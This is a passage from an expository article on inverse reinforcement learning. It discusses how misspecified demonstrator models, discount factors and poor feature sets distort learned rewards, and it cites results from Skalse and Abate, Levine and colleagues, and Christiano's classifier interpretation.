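| Two such policies in sufficiently different MDPs | A constant | Any degree of optimisation | Planning, if the reward depends only on state and action |

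Changing where the robot starts is harmless in every row. Skalse and Abate show that the optimal policies and the ranking carry over to any distribution of starting states, provided every state was reachable in the original MDP.

Maximum margin planning trains on many maps, but the result in the last row does not apply to it. That result needs a demonstrator whose action probabilities reveal how strong his preferences are, whereas the margin method treats each demonstrated path simply as the best one. Cao and colleagues also note that the 2006 paper does not try to estimate a true reward. For optimal demonstrators, they cite work by Amin and colleagues showing that suitably chosen environments can identify a reward on states up to scale and a constant. The two road-and-grass maps with contrasting choices use this idea in a limited way.

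### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

These results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes about this are harmless. No mistake is harmless if the learner assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. But a learner that uses the action model still finds a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A driver who takes a wrong turning on 40% of trips meets this condition, but one who takes it on 60% does not.

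Ranking all policies correctly is harder. A learner using the action model does so only if its sole mistake is about how consistently the demonstrator chooses, and one using the maximum causal entropy model only if its sole mistake is the weight on entropy.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a driver takes a benefit of 1 now over a benefit of 10 five steps later. With his true discount factor of 0.5, the later benefit is worth 0.31 to him now. A learner that assumes 0.9 concludes that the later benefit is worth at most 1.7 when it arrives. A robot that could have that benefit immediately would then undervalue it by a factor of about six. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They also prove that a wrong transition model can make the result wrong. But both theorems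 require exactly the right optimal policies, so a small error in the discount factor may do little damage.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) wanted to measure how large the error in an inferred reward is, using a distance that is small only when optimising one reward in place of the other would be safe. Ordinary distance doesn't work because a reward is far from a thousand times itself, though both rank policies identically, and a tiny reward is close to its negative, though they rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure, called STARC, replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, rescales that to length 1, and takes half the distance between the two results. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when one is the negative of the other.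 They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the reward.

Better models of how people behave should help in inferring their aims. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes others' work on demonstrators who avoid risk or who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. It also reports that Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred reward when the behavioural model was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved.

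Learning the behavioural model from the same data as the reward does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that if a learner fits both together and favours the simplest pair overall, degenerate answers are always available. A driver who wants to be in the lane and steers well behaves exactly like one who wants to be on the verge and always does the opposite of what would get him there. Telling the two apart requires an assumption about people that is not in the recordings.

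These theorems show what can go wrong, but not how often. Crusher drove hundreds of kilometres with learned costs, although its operators were certainly not optimal. Its engineers had restricted the costs to a modest set of terrain features and could test the results before relying on them, but neither precaution establishes what the operators wanted.

### Missing combinations and irrelevant features

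*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, tests how learned rewards transfer when the feature list is poor. The researchers trained several methods on demonstrations of highway driving, then ran the learned policies on a different stretch of highway. One demonstrator was "lawful" and the other an "outlaw". Many of the supplied features had nothing to do with the driving. The researchers' method, FIRL, builds new features from the supplied ones that help and ignores the rest. The table gives results for the lawful driver.

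| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance in feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

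Both margin methods drove at less than half the demonstrator's speed, and Abbeel and Ng's procedure did little better than the random baseline. Results for the outlaw were similar. Boosting made almost no difference because it cannot discard irrelevant features.

Average speed can be a misleading measure of how well a learned reward captures the demonstrator's aims. When Levine, Popović and Koltun started MMPBoost from a single relevant speed feature, it matched the lawful driver's average speed to three decimal places. But in the videos, the learned car sometimes sped in the right lane, and the version trained on the outlaw driver often sped near police cars. The researchers regard both as violations of the key elements of the demonstrated behaviour.

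Some rules depend on combinations of features. Suppose a driver goes fast in the left lane and slowly in the right. If the reward has one weight for each speed and one for each lane, preferring to go fast in the left lane requires a higher weight for fast than for slow, and preferring to go slowly in the right lane requires the reverse. No weights satisfy both, so a designer can include every measurement the driver cares about and still be unable to express the true reward.

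If no feature measures what the demonstrator is avoiding, the learner may penalize something that occurs alongside it. Suppose a driver avoids mud, the robot cannot sense mud, and the mud on the training maps lies under trees. The learner will give trees a high cost. The robot will drive well on those maps, but on a new map with dry woods and muddy fields, it will detour around the woods and get stuck in a field. The comparison shows that a good fit on the training road is weak evidence of a good fit on another road. It does not show how often this failure happens in practice, and it covers only one simulator and was designed by the same people as the winning method.

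### A goal or a classifier

In the essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano interprets Abbeel and Ng's weights as a classifier, which explains some puzzling numbers in the 2004 driving experiment. The weights point from the nearest mixture of earlier policies to the demonstrator, so each weight is proportional to the demonstrator's total for that feature minus the mixture's.

In the "middle lane" style, Abbeel and Ng report a weight of −0.51 for the right lane and −0.28 for the left. The driver never entered either lane, so the difference reflects how much time the learner's earlier policies had spent in each. Similarly, the small positive weight on collisions arises because the earlier policies crashed slightly less than the driver did, not because he liked crashing.

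A classifier is a poor target for strong optimisation. If the second-round weights in the three-policy example are treated as a goal, policy B counts as two and a half times as good as the demonstrated behaviour. This does no harm in Abbeel and Ng's method, because the next round adds B to the list and changes the weights. It would if someone stopped there and gave the weights to a powerful planner as a description of what the demonstrator wanted.

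Christiano says the result can be called either a reward or a classifier, since it should converge towards a criterion for successful human-like performance. He worries about cases where the learner cannot copy the demonstrator exactly, as when a human player collects stars and the agent cannot. He proposes that the human look at what distinguishes their play from the learner's and stop doing it, while still playing for a high score. With linear weights, the human might find these differences by reading the coefficients. The learner then trains a new classifier, and the two repeat the process. Because the human changes the demonstration to suit the learner, the final weights would be even weaker evidence of what the human would have done if left alone.

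The opposing view is that behaviour only reflects a goal, and that the goal is worth learning because it stays the same when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng start from the view that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Cao and colleagues make a similar argument from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour will mispredict their new behaviour. To forecast what they will do, an economist needs to know their actual rewards, not just any rewards that reproduce their past behaviour.

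This is a good reason to want the true reward, but it isn't evidence that a margin method finds it. The case for reading learned weights as the driver's aims is strongest when several maps narrow a trade-off to a small range, such as a penalty for grass between 2 and 2.5 times that for road. Such a ratio describes the driver's choices whichever method computes it. The case is weakest when the weights come from a single setting, because they can then depend on the designer's choice of units or the path the search took.

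A learned reward can separate behaviours well without closely matching the true reward. In the 2025 experiment on language models by Patel and colleagues, the margin reward scored a randomly chosen acceptable output above a randomly chosen toxic one about 89% of the time, but its STARC distance from the true reward was 0.686. On the scale defined above, two rewards at right angles have nothing in common and are 0.707 apart. If Patel and colleagues used the same scaling, the learned reward had very little in common with the true one beyond its ability to rank these outputs.

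The training pairs may explain this, because the learner could use any difference between outputs from before and after detoxification, including changes in length or style unrelated to toxicity. The maximum entropy version, which replaces the margin with a probability model, was no closer to the true reward, though this was only one experiment with small models.
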